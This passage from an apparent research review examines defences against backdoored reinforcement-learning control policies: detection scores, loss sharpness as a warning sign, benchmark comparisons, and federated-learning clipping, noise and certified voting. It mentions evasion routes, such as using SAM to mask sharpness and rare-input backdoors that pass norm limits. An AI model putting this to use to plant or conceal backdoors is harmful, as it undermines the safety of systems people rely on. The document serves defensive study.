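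Across seven games, the average detection score (AUROC) was 0.856 for triggers placed in the policy's input and 0.859 for triggers based on an opponent's behaviour. A score of 0.856 means a randomly chosen triggered step looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal step about 86 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

These scores measure detection, not how well the policy performs afterwards. When a controller rejects an action, it has to do something else, because a spacecraft in flight cannot just stop. False alarms could also harm performance. If the threshold flagged 5 per cent of normal steps, a flight of 1,000 steps would produce about 50 false alarms.

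The 2026 study suggests unusually high sharpness in the training loss as another sign of a backdoor. A provider could monitor sharpness during training, but someone who downloads the finished policy has no training record. Sharpness can also rise for other reasons. SAM reduced sharpness in backdoored policies to about 2 per cent of its previous level on average, so an attacker could use SAM to hide this sign.

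### Why the results cannot be ranked against clipping

The cleaning and monitoring results mostly measure how much reward or how many wins a policy recovers when the trigger is present, while the 2026 study measures how often the policy takes the target action. One measure can improve a lot while the other barely changes.

*BehaviorGuard* illustrates the difference. Suppose an attacker keeps the trigger active for 100 steps, the policy chooses the target action every time, and the defence recognises every step as suspicious. The defence lets the first four actions through and replaces about half of the remaining 96, so the target action still occurs about 52 times. The attack success rate would be 0.52 by the measure in the 2026 study, but the method can still restore a game score completely, because in many games choosing the right action half of the time may be enough.

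The tasks and attacks also differ. Most cleaning tests use video games or contests between two robots, which have much larger inputs than the short lists of numbers in Lunar Lander or CartPole. Scores for the same game are not always comparable. When no trigger was present, the backdoored policies scored about 298 on Breakout in the BIRD paper, 445 in *BehaviorGuard* and 23 in *Plan2Cleanse*.

Comparisons within a paper are more informative than comparisons between papers, but they still depend on the implementation. Provable Defense, an earlier method that filters the policy's input, more than halved the ordinary Breakout score in both the BIRD paper and *BehaviorGuard*. In *Plan2Cleanse*, it lowered that score by only 6 per cent.

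### Clipping and noise in federated learning

The closest precedent for a defence that combines clipping with random noise comes from federated learning, in which many participants each train a copy of a shared model on their own data. Each participant sends the change in its copy's weights to a central server, which averages these updates. A malicious participant can plant a backdoor by sending an update large enough to outweigh the others.

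Sun and colleagues studied a defence against this in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). The server limits the overall size, or norm, of each participant's update $\Delta_i$ before averaging, and then adds a little noise:

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_i\rVert/M)}+\text{noise}$$

Here w is the shared weights, n the number of participants and M the norm limit. With 100 participants, one attacker can move the average by at most M/100 per round. The noise can hide what remains of a small malicious change. Wang and colleagues report in *BACKDOORL* that Sun and colleagues found this reduced the attacks with only a small loss of performance.

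Norm clipping shrinks an update without changing its direction, while clipping each number separately can change the direction. For example, the update (3, 4) has a norm of 5. A norm limit of 1 scales it to (0.6, 0.8), while clipping each number to ±1 gives (1, 1). Norm clipping is therefore more like the shrinking step of shrink-and-perturb than like weight clipping, except that it leaves updates within the limit unchanged.

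This defence depends on honest participants. It limits how much an attacker can contribute to an average, but the publisher of a backdoored policy controls every weight in it. A user who still had the original clean policy could limit how far the backdoored version differs from it, but would do better to use the original. The server also applies the defence during training, as in the 2026 study, not to a finished model.

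*Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes backdoors that can get past the defence even where it applies. They are based on inputs that honest participants seldom have in their data. Few honest updates therefore counteract the backdoor, and the attacker can keep each malicious update small enough to pass the norm limit. Control policies may have a similar weakness, because a trigger such as an upside-down lander rarely appears in normal flight.

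CRFL, the certified method from 2021, limits the weights and adds noise during training. It then makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a majority vote among their predictions. If the vote is decisive enough, the method can prove that no backdoor below a certain size would have changed the prediction. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger backdoors, but it also makes the model less accurate.

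That guarantee does not apply to a downloaded control policy, because it depends on clipping and noise in every round of training. Clipping the finished weights and adding noise once does not meet that condition. The proof also does not cover an attacker who alters rewards and actions.

Reinforcement learning also makes a proof harder. In classification, researchers can compare training on the same examples with and without the trigger, but a control policy's actions determine which states it visits next. One early change can therefore lead to entirely different training data, and a proof would have to account for all the later differences.

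Even a valid guarantee for each decision might not protect a whole episode. The vote uses a random sample of noisy models, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance were 0.1 per cent and the errors were independent, the probability of at least one error in 1,000 decisions would be

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$$

A stricter confidence level would lower this figure but require more noisy copies. Majority voting is also harder to apply to robot torques, because it needs a fixed set of choices and a torque can take any value in a range. A guarantee for a policy that outputs torques would have to bound how much each torque could change and how far those changes could push the robot off course over an episode.
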